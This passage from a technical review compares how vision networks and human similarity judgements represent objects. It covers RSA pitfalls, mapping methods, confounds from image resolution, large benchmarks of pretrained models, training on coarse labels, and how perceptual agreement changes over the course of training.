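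The paper first tested the methods on networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. A good method should rate the same layer in two such networks as similar and still distinguish different layers. The strictest method, which matches individual units, did badly because it often rated the same layer in two networks as dissimilar. A seven-layer network used as the mapping was too flexible and blurred the differences between layers. The best method was intermediate in flexibility. It undid the activation function, applied a linear transformation and then reapplied the activation function. In human brain scans, ordinary penalised linear regression was best both at predicting one person's responses from another's and at distinguishing visual areas. The paper also recommends mapping in both directions, because predicting the network from the brain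 can reveal network features that the brain lacks.

These results conflict less with Avitan and Golan's than they seem to, because the two studies used different data and asked different questions. Thobani and colleagues had responses from many units or brain locations to each image, and mainly tested whether a method could tell layers or areas apart. Avitan and Golan had only one noisy choice per triplet and tried to identify which of 20 networks had produced the choices. Even with brain data, networks with equal scores can differ. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) found cases in which a pretrained network and a random one predicted brain responses about equally well but captured different dimensions of them.

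*Beyond linear regression* (2022) also argues on practical grounds that comparisons without a fitted mapping are almost always infeasible in cognitive neuroscience, partly because nobody knows beforehand which neurons in a given person will respond to, say, faces. This argument is weaker for similarity judgements, because a network's distances already predict a choice for every triplet. The argument from individual differences still applies, because people repeat their own odd-one-out choices far more often than they agree with others. A low zero-shot score may therefore partly reflect differences no larger than those between two people. Under Thobani and colleagues' rule, a probe for judgements would be just flexible enough to turn one person's similarities into another's.

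Better test items can also help, and they require no fitting. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks that shared the VGG-16 architecture but had learned different tasks. On randomly chosen frontal faces, no two networks differed significantly in how well they predicted people's judgements. The team then used gradient ascent to generate pairs of faces on which the networks disagreed. In simulations, these pairs made it easier to identify which network had produced the answers. The answers always came from a separately trained copy of that network, so the quirks of one training run could not help identify it. With human participants, the pairs revealed clear differences between the networks. For instance, networks trained on real photographs predicted people's judgements better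 than their counterparts trained on synthetic faces.

### Same features, dissimilar geometry

RSA involves no fitting, but it can mislead in another way. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. In their simplest experiment, each network had to output two features of the list. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. After training, the networks output both with perfect accuracy on new lists, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the output.

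The gap arises partly because networks learn the easy feature first. When the team trained the hard feature to completion before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. A network can also compute the hard feature in many ways, which spreads its variance over several intermediate patterns. When the team trained the hard feature first and counted all the patterns formed by the four inputs, the gap disappeared.

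RSA was then used to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple features. Euclidean and cosine distances gave much the same result.

A toy calculation shows how variance can have this effect. Suppose networks A and B each represent an easy feature and a hard feature, using one unit for each. Both features take the value 0 or 1. Network A multiplies the easy feature by 3, and network B multiplies the hard feature by 3. Network C represents only the easy feature, also multiplied by 3. The table shows the squared distances between inputs.

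| The two inputs differ in | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature only | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Hard feature only | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Both features | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The four possible inputs form six pairs, two for each row. B represents the same two features as A, but their distances correlate at −0.32 across the six pairs. C lacks one of those features, yet its distances correlate with A's at 0.99. Fitting one weight per unit would turn B's geometry into A's, but no weights could give C the missing feature.

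A difference in variance between features that has no effect on the current task can still affect how the network generalises on a later one. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of the finished representations, using labels that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one.

The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. Residual networks, in which shortcuts carry activations past some layers, represented the shape of single objects more strongly than their colour, although they had learned colour first. For a retrained network, the order of learning may matter more than the general bias. If the network relearns its features in a new order, the distances between its representations could differ from those in the original even after it regains full accuracy.

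### Image resolution and average activations

The size of the input images can also affect a comparison. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, Leutenegger (2026) trained small networks on images 32 pixels wide, using several learning rules, and used RSA to compare their first layer with scans of three people's primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. At 32 pixels, a network trained by backpropagation, the standard method, correlated with V1 at 0.046 and an untrained network at 0.045. At 224 pixels, the usual size in such studies, the trained network's correlation fell to 0.023 and the untrained network's rose to 0.053. The ranking of backpropagation and a rule based on the timing of nerve impulses also reversed, though the differences between those two were tiny.

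Whether training seemed to reduce the network's match with V1 depended on resolution. Measured at 224 pixels, the match fell from 0.053 to 0.023 during training, but at 32 pixels the same network's match ended almost exactly where it had started.

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (Leutenegger, 2026), a follow-up study, qualifies the result. Leutenegger tested all 36 combinations of four ways of normalising the units, three distance measures and three ways of normalising the brain responses. Only the original combination showed a strong effect of resolution. When every unit was rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the images, the gap between the trained and untrained networks changed by 0.002 from 32 to 224 pixels, compared with 0.031 originally, and the trained network was slightly ahead at 224 pixels. A fitted regression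 also favoured the trained network, both in this data set and in a second one with eight people.

The original analysis used correlation distance, which, like cosine similarity, depends on each unit's average activation across the images. Two images with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding 10 to the first unit for every image gives (11, 0) and (10, 1), which have a similarity of 0.995, although the Euclidean distance between them has not changed. In a larger set of images, such a shift can change which pairs are most similar.

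These results come from brain data, and the effect may be smaller for judgements of objects. The V1 correlations were so low that a single brightness value per image matched V1 as well as the best network did. In LOC, a later area that responds to objects, the trained network was a better match than the untrained one at both resolutions, and at 224 pixels it remained better after the units were rescaled. The sensitivity to average activations also applies to judgements of objects, because zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy is usually computed from cosine similarity. If fine-tuning raises the average activation of a few units, the score can change even when the Euclidean distances do not.

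### Comparing a network before and after a change

Comparing a network before and after damage or fine-tuning is simpler than comparing 20 networks, because nobody has to work out which one generated the data. But the same problems can make the two versions look different when they aren't, or hide a real difference.

Both versions need to be tested on the same items, at the same resolution and with the same preprocessing. If fine-tuning used larger images than pretraining, it is worth testing both versions at both sizes, and repeating the analysis after subtracting each unit's average. Items on which the two versions disagree will be more informative than random ones, as they were for Guo and colleagues, but they also make a small change look large, so a random set should be included too.

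The rule for choosing a layer must also be the same for each version of the network. Guo and colleagues found that middle layers best predicted judgements of frontal synthetic faces, while late layers best predicted judgements of realistic faces in the two networks that performed well on them. They chose the layer for each participant using only the other participants' answers. In Leutenegger's first study, the untrained network's lead at 32 pixels was close to zero with a fixed layer, but 0.011 when each network used its best one. Fixing the layer in advance shows what happened at that point in the network. If the best layer is chosen separately for each version, the comparison tests whether the match survives anywhere, but it could miss a loss in the layer that the output depends on.

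Each version should have both a zero-shot score and a probe score, so that a change of emphasis can be distinguished from a loss of information. With a probe score alone, a change could go undetected, because fitting can make two quite different geometries similar. The probes for the two versions should use the same triplets and the same range of penalties.

The last requirement is a control network. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) argues that comparisons with the brain always need an untrained network of the same architecture, to separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. A study of damage and retraining similarly needs a copy of the original network that receives the same further training without the damage. Suppose odd-one-out accuracy is 50 per cent at the start, 46 per cent after damage and retraining, and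 47 per cent in the control. Three of the four lost points then come from the extra training and one from the damage. Both conditions need several runs to show whether a one-point difference exceeds the ordinary variation between runs.

Researchers can also test their own design with a small recovery simulation. They generate synthetic answers from the original network, matching the human answers in number and noise, and check whether the original network predicts them better than the altered version does. If the original often fails to do better, the design is too weak for a finding of "no change" to mean much.

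## Comparisons across finished models

Many trained networks are free to download, so the easiest way to study alignment is to measure a large number of them once each and see what the most closely aligned ones have in common. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues established this approach by testing almost 80 networks on the THINGS odd-one-out task. Most were trained to classify ImageNet photographs, with designs ranging from AlexNet to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another. Others were trained without labels or on captioned images. One very large vision transformer was trained on JFT-3B, a private collection of about three billion labelled photographs.

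### Accuracy, size and architecture

Zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy ranged from about 37 per cent, for a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, to about 54 per cent, for one trained on JFT-3B. The lowest accuracy was about a ninth of the way from chance to the noise ceiling, and the highest was about three fifths of the way.

ImageNet accuracy hardly predicted where a network fell in this range. Its correlation with alignment was 0.099, so it accounted for about 1 per cent of the variance in alignment. With linear probes, the correlation was only about 0.2.

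Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the triplet format, which is unusual for a classifier, could explain the weak correlation between ImageNet accuracy and agreement with human choices. They used 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs sorted into 20 broad classes. Two images in each triplet shared a class, and the third was the correct answer. Accuracy on these triplets correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.70. Better classifiers are therefore better at finding the odd one out when category labels determine the answer, but only slightly better when human judgements determine it.

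The number of parameters had no visible effect on alignment, and architecture had very little. NASNet-L and Inception-V1 were trained with the same objective, and NASNet-L scored seven points higher on ImageNet (80.8 against 73.6 per cent) but only about one point higher on the human triplets (51.7 against 50.4). The conclusions also held for two smaller sets of judgements, in which people had arranged photographs by similarity.

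### Training objective and data

The objective mattered much more. The networks in this table all have the same 50-layer architecture, ResNet-50, and learned from ImageNet photographs. The figures are percentages.

| Objective | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, cosine softmax | 77.9 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Labels, ordinary softmax | 76.9 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| Labels, penalty on large scores | 77.7 | 47.7 | 54.2 |
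| No labels, contrastive (MoCo-v2) | 66.4 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| No labels, contrastive (SimCLR) | 69.7 | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| No labels, non-contrastive (Barlow Twins) | 71.8 | 42.4 | 50.5 |
| No labels, non-contrastive (SwAV) | 74.9 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| No labels, predicting rotation (RotNet) | 54.9 | 39.8 | 50.8 |

The three label-trained networks are within a point of one another on ImageNet but up to five points apart in zero-shot alignment. A fourth was trained with label smoothing, which assigns a little probability to every wrong label. It reached 77.6 per cent on ImageNet but only 45.8 per cent on the triplets. Cosine softmax may have done best partly because it scores each label by an angle, much as the zero-shot test compares photographs.

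Contrastive training makes the representations of two altered copies of a photograph similar and those of different photographs dissimilar. Non-contrastive methods only make the copies' representations similar. They gave better ImageNet accuracy than contrastive methods but worse alignment with human judgements. With a probe, SimCLR, a contrastive method, aligns as well as the ordinary classifier, so it seems to have learned the information behind human choices but to weight it differently.

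Training data also made a difference. Three vision transformers trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version with about 21,000 labels, scored 6 to 7 points higher zero-shot than their counterparts trained on ordinary ImageNet. In a fourth pair, the larger data set did not improve probe accuracy. The networks trained on captioned images or JFT-3B reached probe accuracies of 60 to 61.5 per cent, compared with about 57 for the best ImageNet networks. Their accuracies differed little even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone will close the remaining gap. Avitan and Golan point out that the top two networks in the probe ranking are very different, one trained on captions and the other on labels, so the ranking does not show which kind of training is the most human-like.

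### Concepts that networks match well and badly

An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of object. To find these differences, the researchers used a version of VICE, the model fitted directly to human responses, that described each object by 45 properties. They kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, which raises the best possible score to 100 per cent, and sorted them by the most prominent property in the pair that people had put together.

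Networks did well on properties related to food and animals but badly on those related to sports and royal objects, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet. A likely reason is that a crown and a throne belong together because of what people know about them, while animals often share visible features such as fur and eyes.

The best network also depended on the concept. ResNets trained with cosine softmax had the highest zero-shot scores for vehicles, and caption-trained networks had some of the lowest. For one animal-related property, the ImageNet networks were clearly the worst. After a linear probe, the caption-trained networks and the JFT-3B transformer led on almost every concept, and their lead was particularly wide for sport.

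### Visual and semantic dimensions

These properties came from human choices, so they cannot show what a network's choices depend on. Mahner and colleagues (2025) treated VGG-16 as another participant. They took its representations of 24,102 THINGS photographs, sampled 20 million triplets and recorded the pair with the largest dot product in each triplet as the network's choice. They then fitted VICE separately to these choices and to the 4.7 million human ones.

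VICE starts with 150 dimensions and gives every image a random value on each. It then adjusts the values to predict the choices, pushing most values towards zero. It allows no negative values, so that one dimension cannot cancel another. It also drops any dimension that clearly applies to fewer than five objects. This left 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

Two members of the laboratory labelled each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food"), mixed or unclear, without knowing which dimensions came from VGG-16. They agreed on 82 per cent, and a third rater settled the rest. Most human dimensions were semantic, while a much larger share of VGG-16's were visual or mixed. Four other networks differed from people in the same way, though the difference was smaller for CLIP.

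Some network dimensions resembled human ones only superficially. VGG-16 had one that seemed to represent animals, but some animals scored very low on it and some cages and pieces of mesh scored high. Removing one dimension at a time showed which dimensions each choice depended on. In a sizeable share of triplets, VGG-16 and people made the same choice based on different dimensions, which odd-one-out accuracy counts as full agreement.

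The raters belonged to the same laboratory, but a separate check based on text descriptions also found the visual bias. A more serious limitation is that participants chose their own criterion, so the result reflects what people do by default, not everything they can perceive.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 162 networks, using a different factorisation that gave each network 50 dimensions. They scored each dimension by how consistently it recurred in the other networks. Raters could not interpret 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, but they judged 80 per cent of the most shared ones to be at least partly semantic. Networks with more widely shared dimensions also predicted human choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. The more shared half of each network's dimensions gave an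 average odd-one-out accuracy of 42 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the other half. Networks may therefore favour visual properties overall and still share semantic dimensions that account for much of their agreement with people.

### The dispute over performance

Researchers disagree about whether better task performance brings networks closer to people, and much of the evidence comes from brain recordings. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that it once did but no longer does. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark, newer networks got better at predicting recordings from the monkey inferior temporal cortex until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, when they explained roughly half of the variance in the recordings. Beyond that point, the predictions got worse as accuracy rose.

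Tests of hundreds of networks on another set of monkey recordings showed a similar reversal. EVA-02, a 2023 network that labels ImageNet photographs more accurately than people do, predicted these recordings no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. A third test compared the parts of an image that networks relied on with the parts people had marked as important for recognising the object, and agreement again fell among the most accurate networks.

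Two other large comparisons found no such decline. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between ImageNet accuracy and brain alignment across 594 vision models. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, and found that brain alignment rose with the amount of pretraining and then levelled off.

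These findings are less contradictory than they look. The trend lines that Linsley and colleagues draw follow the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy, and those can get worse while the average network improves. Gokce and colleagues plotted brain alignment against the resources used in pretraining, not against accuracy, and summarised it with the curve

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^(−α)

where S is the alignment score, X is the amount of pretraining and E is the plateau. If A and α are positive, this curve can only rise towards E, so it could not represent a gentle decline at the top even if there were one.

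None of these tests used similarity judgements, which can differ considerably from brain recordings. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, four behavioural tests of how people group what they see. In one, the models had to recognise objects from 80 silhouettes. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the human participants, but only four of those matched people's mistakes, image by image, as consistently as people matched one another's. Across all the models, accuracy and this consistency had a weak positive rank correlation of 0.38.

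The other tests included THINGS object triplets and an odd-one-out task with colours. Among the networks with accessible representations, DINOv2, which learned without labels, matched people best on colours but was only average on objects, where CLIP did best. The commercial models answered in words, so their scores describe their answers and not necessarily the geometry of their representations.

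Mahner and colleagues provide further indirect evidence. The degree to which a network's dimensions were shared predicted human choices well (a correlation of 0.76) but was unrelated to ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) and to size (0.08). This doesn't settle how accuracy relates to alignment, because if 0.76 and −0.04 are treated as ordinary correlations over the same networks, the correlation between accuracy and alignment could be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.62.

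For similarity judgements, the most direct evidence is still the near-zero correlation between accuracy and alignment reported by Muttenthaler and colleagues. This suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to alignment, but not that further progress makes networks less human-like. High accuracy also seems unnecessary for alignment, since networks trained on a few very broad classes outscored every pretrained network tested in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*.

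### Fine and coarse judgements

Part of the disagreement may come from treating similarity as one thing. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) compared six vision transformers on fine-grained judgements from NIGHTS, a collection of choices between closely related pictures, and on coarse-grained judgements from THINGS. The table gives the results in per cent.

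| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Fine-grained | Coarse-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 78.2 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 78.9 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 84.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | No labels | 83.9 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | Captions | 78.2 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 80.0 | 85.1 | 40.8 |

Fine-grained alignment is high for every network, while coarse-grained alignment is lower and varies more. The raw scores exaggerate the difference in level because the two tasks have different chance levels and ceilings, but the pattern remains after correcting for these. The paper gives chance as 33 per cent for both tasks, but people in a NIGHTS trial choose between two pictures, so guessing should give 50 per cent. Even with a ceiling of 100 per cent for NIGHTS, the networks cover 67 to 76 per cent of the distance from chance to the ceiling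 on fine-grained judgements, compared with only 22 to 51 per cent on coarse-grained ones.

A finding by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić may explain this. Different networks agree mainly on which items are close neighbours, and much less on the overall arrangement. Fine-grained judgements depend on close neighbours, whereas coarse ones depend on how whole categories are arranged.

Across the six networks in the table, ImageNet accuracy also correlates positively with fine-grained alignment (0.91) but negatively with coarse-grained alignment (−0.71). Six networks are far too few to establish either relationship, and the fine-grained scores span only about four points. Still, better performance could plausibly improve fine-grained alignment and weaken coarse-grained alignment.

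The researchers also showed people what a feature inside a network responds to and asked them to point to where it would respond in a new image. People did this better for networks with higher coarse-grained alignment (a correlation of 0.84), but fine-grained alignment did not predict their success. In their longer paper, Colin and colleagues caution that six networks are too few to separate properties that happen to vary together.

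### Differences between networks and changes within one

Adding more networks does not remove this problem, because downloaded networks differ in data, objective, training time and many smaller choices at once. For example, the comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues includes two sets of ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, from different sources but all trained on ImageNet labels. In one set, probe accuracy is about 56 per cent at every depth. In the other, it falls from 53.7 to 52.1 and then 50.7 per cent as the networks get deeper, while ImageNet accuracy rises from 80.9 to 82.3 per cent. The lack of a decline in the first set suggests that the decline in the second comes from how those networks were trained, but someone who had tested only the second set might have concluded that depth or ImageNet accuracy harms alignment.

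Comparing networks that differ in only one respect, as the researchers did for objectives and architectures, is only a partial remedy because it still gives one measurement per network, taken after training. For example, two untrained networks might both have an odd-one-out accuracy of 35 per cent. Training might then bring the first to 75 per cent on ImageNet and 50 per cent on the triplets, and the second to 80 per cent on ImageNet and 45 per cent on the triplets. Alignment would have risen in both, but the network with the higher ImageNet accuracy would be less aligned. Alignment could also have peaked halfway through training and then fallen, which the final measurements would not show.

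Most of the networks behind the correlation of 0.099 score between 70 and 90 per cent on ImageNet. A correlation within that range is little evidence of how alignment changes while a network improves from chance to 70 per cent, or while a badly damaged one recovers. The ResNet-50 results show, however, that networks with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy, trained on the same photographs, can differ by seven points in alignment. A retrained network could therefore regain its accuracy without regaining its alignment with human judgements.

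## Experiments that vary training or follow it over time

Researchers can avoid the confounding differences between finished networks by training networks from scratch under conditions that differ in only one respect. This can show that a choice of labels or images changes the representational geometry. Researchers can also save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and measure each one to see when agreement with people appears and whether it later declines. The clearest results on training labels concern conceptual judgements, while the clearest results from checkpoints concern perceptual ones, so a finding from one design may not carry over to the other.

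### Training on two to 64 broad classes

In *An extremely coarse feedback signal is sufficient for learning human-aligned visual representations*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) studied how much detail training labels need. They devised a way to make labels at any level of coarseness without asking people for them. Their study produced the networks mentioned earlier that outscored every pretrained network after learning only a few very broad classes.

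The procedure starts with a pretrained source network, such as CLIP or AlexNet. Mehta and Bonner computed its representations of 1.26 million ImageNet photographs, scaled each one to length 1 and found the principal components. Every photograph has a score on each component. Photographs above the median score get a 1 for that component and the rest get a 0. With three components, the digits b₁, b₂ and b₃ give eight classes, numbered from 0 to 7:

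class = 4b₁ + 2b₂ + b₃

A photograph above the median on the first and third components but not on the second therefore belongs to class 5. Each added component splits the existing classes, so one to six components give 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 classes. Although each component divides the photographs in half, the resulting classes can differ in size. The eight classes derived from CLIP contain between 94,073 and 221,129 photographs each. CLIP's first component separates natural objects from manufactured ones, as a person might, but its second separates big cats from fruit on branches, which few people would choose as a basic division.

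New networks then learned these labels, starting from random weights rather than the source network's. The main design used a network much like AlexNet, with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. Every condition used the same photographs, preprocessing and optimiser, and ran for 20 epochs (passes through the training photographs) with three random seeds. Only the labels and the number of output scores changed. The baseline learned the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and correctly labelled 74 per cent of held-out photographs.

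The researchers measured conceptual alignment by applying RSA to the 1,854 THINGS objects, taking the human dissimilarities from the 66-number descriptions fitted to people's choices. They used 370 objects to choose a layer from each network and scored that layer on the other 1,484. They excluded the output scores so that the comparison would not depend directly on how many classes a network had.

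Networks trained on 2 to 64 classes, with labels derived from CLIP or AlexNet, all aligned better with human judgements than the 1,000-class baseline. Two classes brought a large improvement, four and eight brought more, and the gains then levelled off. In a comparison of 380 objects, the network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes correlated with the human data at 0.576, and the baseline at 0.392. The eight-class network also matched people better than the baseline did on 82 per cent of the 1,854 objects, judged by each object's similarities to all the others. Networks trained with coarse labels on only ten photographs from each ImageNet category, about 10,000 in total, also aligned better than the baseline trained on the full set.

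The eight-class network also matched or beat ten pretrained networks, including two versions of CLIP and DINOv3. This comparison is much less informative than the one with the 1,000-class baseline, where only the labels differed. The pretrained networks had learned from other data by other methods, and Mehta and Bonner did not test whether the lead over them was statistically significant.

Label smoothing may have put the baseline at a disadvantage. All the networks used it, including the coarse ones, but its effect may differ between eight classes and 1,000. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparison of 1,000-class ResNets, label smoothing was associated with a zero-shot accuracy about five points lower. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the coarse networks also did better than pretrained classifiers with other training recipes.

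The advantage also appeared in a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a more recent convolutional network, ConvNeXt. These experiments ran each condition once, and the researchers measured the transformer after 20 epochs of a 90-epoch schedule.

### Which broad classes work

The benefit of coarse labels depends on how they are made. Mehta and Bonner also made labels from raw pixels, by shrinking each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and splitting the set along the principal components of the colour values. Networks trained on these labels had much lower brain alignment, in people and macaques, than networks trained on labels from CLIP or AlexNet. For the THINGS judgements, they report an advantage over the baseline with the CLIP and AlexNet labels but do not claim one for the pixel labels.

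The good labels could carry over what the source network had learned. A choice among eight classes gives at most three bits of information about a photograph, but CLIP's training on captions determined where the boundaries between classes lie. Captions are not essential, however, because labels from two other sources also beat the baseline on THINGS. Labels derived from DINOv3, which learned without any human labels, did so with eight or more classes, though not clearly with two or four. Labels from WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns compiled by people, did so with ten or more. The placement of the boundaries does seem to matter more when there are very few classes, because two CLIP classes brought an advantage but two to four WordNet classes did not. Each WordNet condition had only one run.

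Mehta and Bonner repeated their comparison of the coarse and 1,000-class networks after reducing both networks' representations to their first *k* principal components, for values of *k* from 1 to 50. From three components onwards, the coarse network matched the THINGS judgements better, and the gap persisted as *k* grew. If coarse training merely discarded detail and left the broad structure that a 1,000-class network also contains, removing detail from the 1,000-class network should have closed the gap. The result suggests instead that the two kinds of training emphasise different things from the first few components onwards. However, they measured both networks at the layer that suited the coarse one, which favours it in the comparison.

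### Why eight classes can give a more human-like geometry than 1,000

Ordinary classification training treats all wrong answers alike. The loss for a photograph of a husky depends only on the probability that the network gives to "husky", so mistaking it for a malamute is penalised as much as mistaking it for a lorry. Because huskies and malamutes look so similar, the network must exaggerate their differences to tell them apart, and the loss doesn't reward keeping them closer to each other than to lorries. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, all the classes end up equally far apart. If the network is trained on eight broad classes instead, the two dogs will usually share a label. The loss then rewards separating both dogs from lorries, but not from each other.

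A small example shows how much this can affect RSA. Suppose people rank the six pairs among a husky, a malamute, a lorry and a bus by similarity. The two dogs come first, the two vehicles second, and the four mixed pairs take the last four places. If a network places all four objects at equal distances, those distances carry no information about the human ranking. If it instead gives both dogs one representation and both vehicles another, it cannot distinguish a husky from a malamute, but its distances still have a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the human ranks.

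Real networks lie between these extremes. When Mehta and Bonner plotted the representations of a network trained on four classes, the classes formed separate clusters, each with plenty of internal variation. In a 1,000-class network, the same four groups of photographs overlapped. On the THINGS objects, groups such as animals, food and vehicles were clearly divided in both the human data and the eight-class network, but were arranged more diffusely in the 1,000-class networks.

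The example also shows that this benchmark is likely to miss fine distinctions. A high RSA correlation on a varied set of objects depends mainly on the broad divisions. The figure of 82 per cent has the same limitation, since each object's score covers its similarities to everything else in the set. A network trained on eight classes might do no better than the baseline, or even worse, at judging whether a wolf is more like a fox or a bear. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people need finer distinctions too, and suggest training on coarse labels first and fine ones later. It remains unknown whether the human-like geometry would survive the second stage, which would be a form of fine-tuning.

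It is also unclear whether the 1,000-class network lacks the broad distinctions or just gives them too little weight. The study used only RSA for the similarity judgements, but for scans of human visual cortex it also fitted regressions. In those regressions, the coarse networks approached the baseline with eight classes and matched it with 32, but did not beat it. If the same holds for judgements, much of the coarse networks' advantage on THINGS may come from giving broad distinctions more weight. A linear probe fitted to human choices would test this directly.

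### Mixing training objectives

Researchers have run controlled experiments on perceptual judgements too. Networks that learn to classify images and networks that learn to generate them have each seemed more human-like in some comparisons, but they usually differ in architecture and data as well. Chang Ortega and colleagues removed these differences by training one architecture on a mixture of the two objectives. Their networks produce a score for each label, as a classifier does, and use the same scores to estimate how probable the image itself is. Training maximises

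L = (1 − α) L_D + α c L_G

where L_D rewards correct labels and L_G rewards giving high probability to real images. The factor *c* rescales the second part so that both have a similar influence on the weights. At α = 0 the network learns only to classify, and at α = 1 it learns only the distribution of images.

The network with α = 0.6 agreed best with the human judgements of distorted patches collected by Zhang and colleagues. In the stricter same-or-different test it scored 57.5 per cent, close to the best conventional classifier's 58.4 per cent. The team also compared networks with people's judgements of surface gloss. In 2021, Katherine Storrs, Barton Anderson and Roland Fleming had found that a generative network predicted these better than a classifier. When the team held the architecture constant, the pure classifier beat the pure generative network, and an even mixture beat both.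 The earlier result may therefore have reflected the architectures more than the objectives.

The best mixture ranged from α = 0.3 to α = 0.8 across the study's six benchmarks. None of these benchmarks tests conceptual similarity between different objects, so the results do not show whether a mixed objective would improve odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS.

### Training on noisy and blurred images

Changing the training images can also affect agreement with human perception, even without labels. In *From Images to Perception*, Hernández-Cámara, Malo and Laparra (2025) trained a small network modelled on the path from the retina to V1, the primary visual cortex. A second network reversed its operations to reconstruct the input image from its representation. They trained the pair on about 200,000 ImageNet photographs, in some cases adding noise or blur to the input and training the networks to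 recover the clean photograph. They then measured how much the network's activations changed between original and distorted images from TID2013, a database of human quality ratings, and correlated that change with the ratings.

Adding noise to the training images increased agreement with people up to a standard deviation of about 0.1, after which agreement fell. A slight blur also increased agreement, but a stronger one reduced it. A penalty that pushed activations towards zero had a similar but smaller effect. When the network simply reconstructed clean photographs, agreement was highest in the final layers before reconstruction began, the part meant to resemble V1.

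One explanation is that removing a little noise forces a network to separate the structure of an image from random variation, while heavy noise destroys detail that people still notice. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also suggest that the human visual system may be tuned to remove these particular amounts of distortion. One architecture and one set of ratings are limited evidence for that claim, and the location of the peak could depend on which distortions TID2013 contains and how strong they are.

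Blur has a broader effect on networks trained to classify. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional architectures in three ways: on clear images, on mostly clear images with some blur, and on equal proportions of images at five levels of blur, including none. The networks trained with strong blur relied more on coarse patterns and less on fine texture. Given a picture with the shape of a dog and the texture of a clock, they were more likely than the other networks to choose "dog", as people do, though their preference for shape was still weaker than people's.

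Blur training also improved brain alignment. When Jang and Tong combined clear images with versions that kept only the coarse or only the fine detail, blur-trained networks matched human brain scans better than standard networks did in both early and later visual areas. In recordings from macaques viewing clear images, blur-trained networks were a better match in the first two visual areas but not in two later ones. Part of the improvement came from the networks separating objects less well. When only the fine detail remained, early visual areas in people responded similarly to different objects. Standard networks separated these images easily, whereas blur-trained networks confused them more, as the brain did. These comparisons used brain recordings and classification, so they do not show whether blur training brings the networks' distances between images closer to people's similarity judgements.

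### Perceptual agreement rises and then falls

Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, varied how networks were trained and also tested checkpoints from during training. They trained 722 networks on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the size of the distorted patches in Zhang and colleagues' data. For each network, they added up the differences in activations over several layers, used the totals to choose between distorted patches, and scored the choices as Zhang and colleagues had. The scores range narrowly, from 64.3 for an untrained network to 73.9 for a typical person.

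The score rose early in training, then fell while classification accuracy was still improving. The ResNets peaked within the first few epochs, when they labelled only 15 to 25 per cent of photographs correctly. The vision transformers peaked later, at around 60 epochs, when their accuracy was 40 to 50 per cent. In the table, the number after "ResNet" is the number of layers.

| Network | Best score during training | Score after full training | Decline |
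|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.6 | 69.1 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-200 | 69.5 | 67.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-B/8 | 68.7 | 67.6 | 1.1 |
| ViT-L/4 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 0.5 |

A decline of one or two points is substantial because the whole improvement over an untrained network is only about five. If ResNet-200 started near 64.3, it lost more than a third of its gain by the end of training. ResNet training reduces the size of the weight changes in steps, and each reduction brought a jump in accuracy and a matching drop in perceptual agreement.

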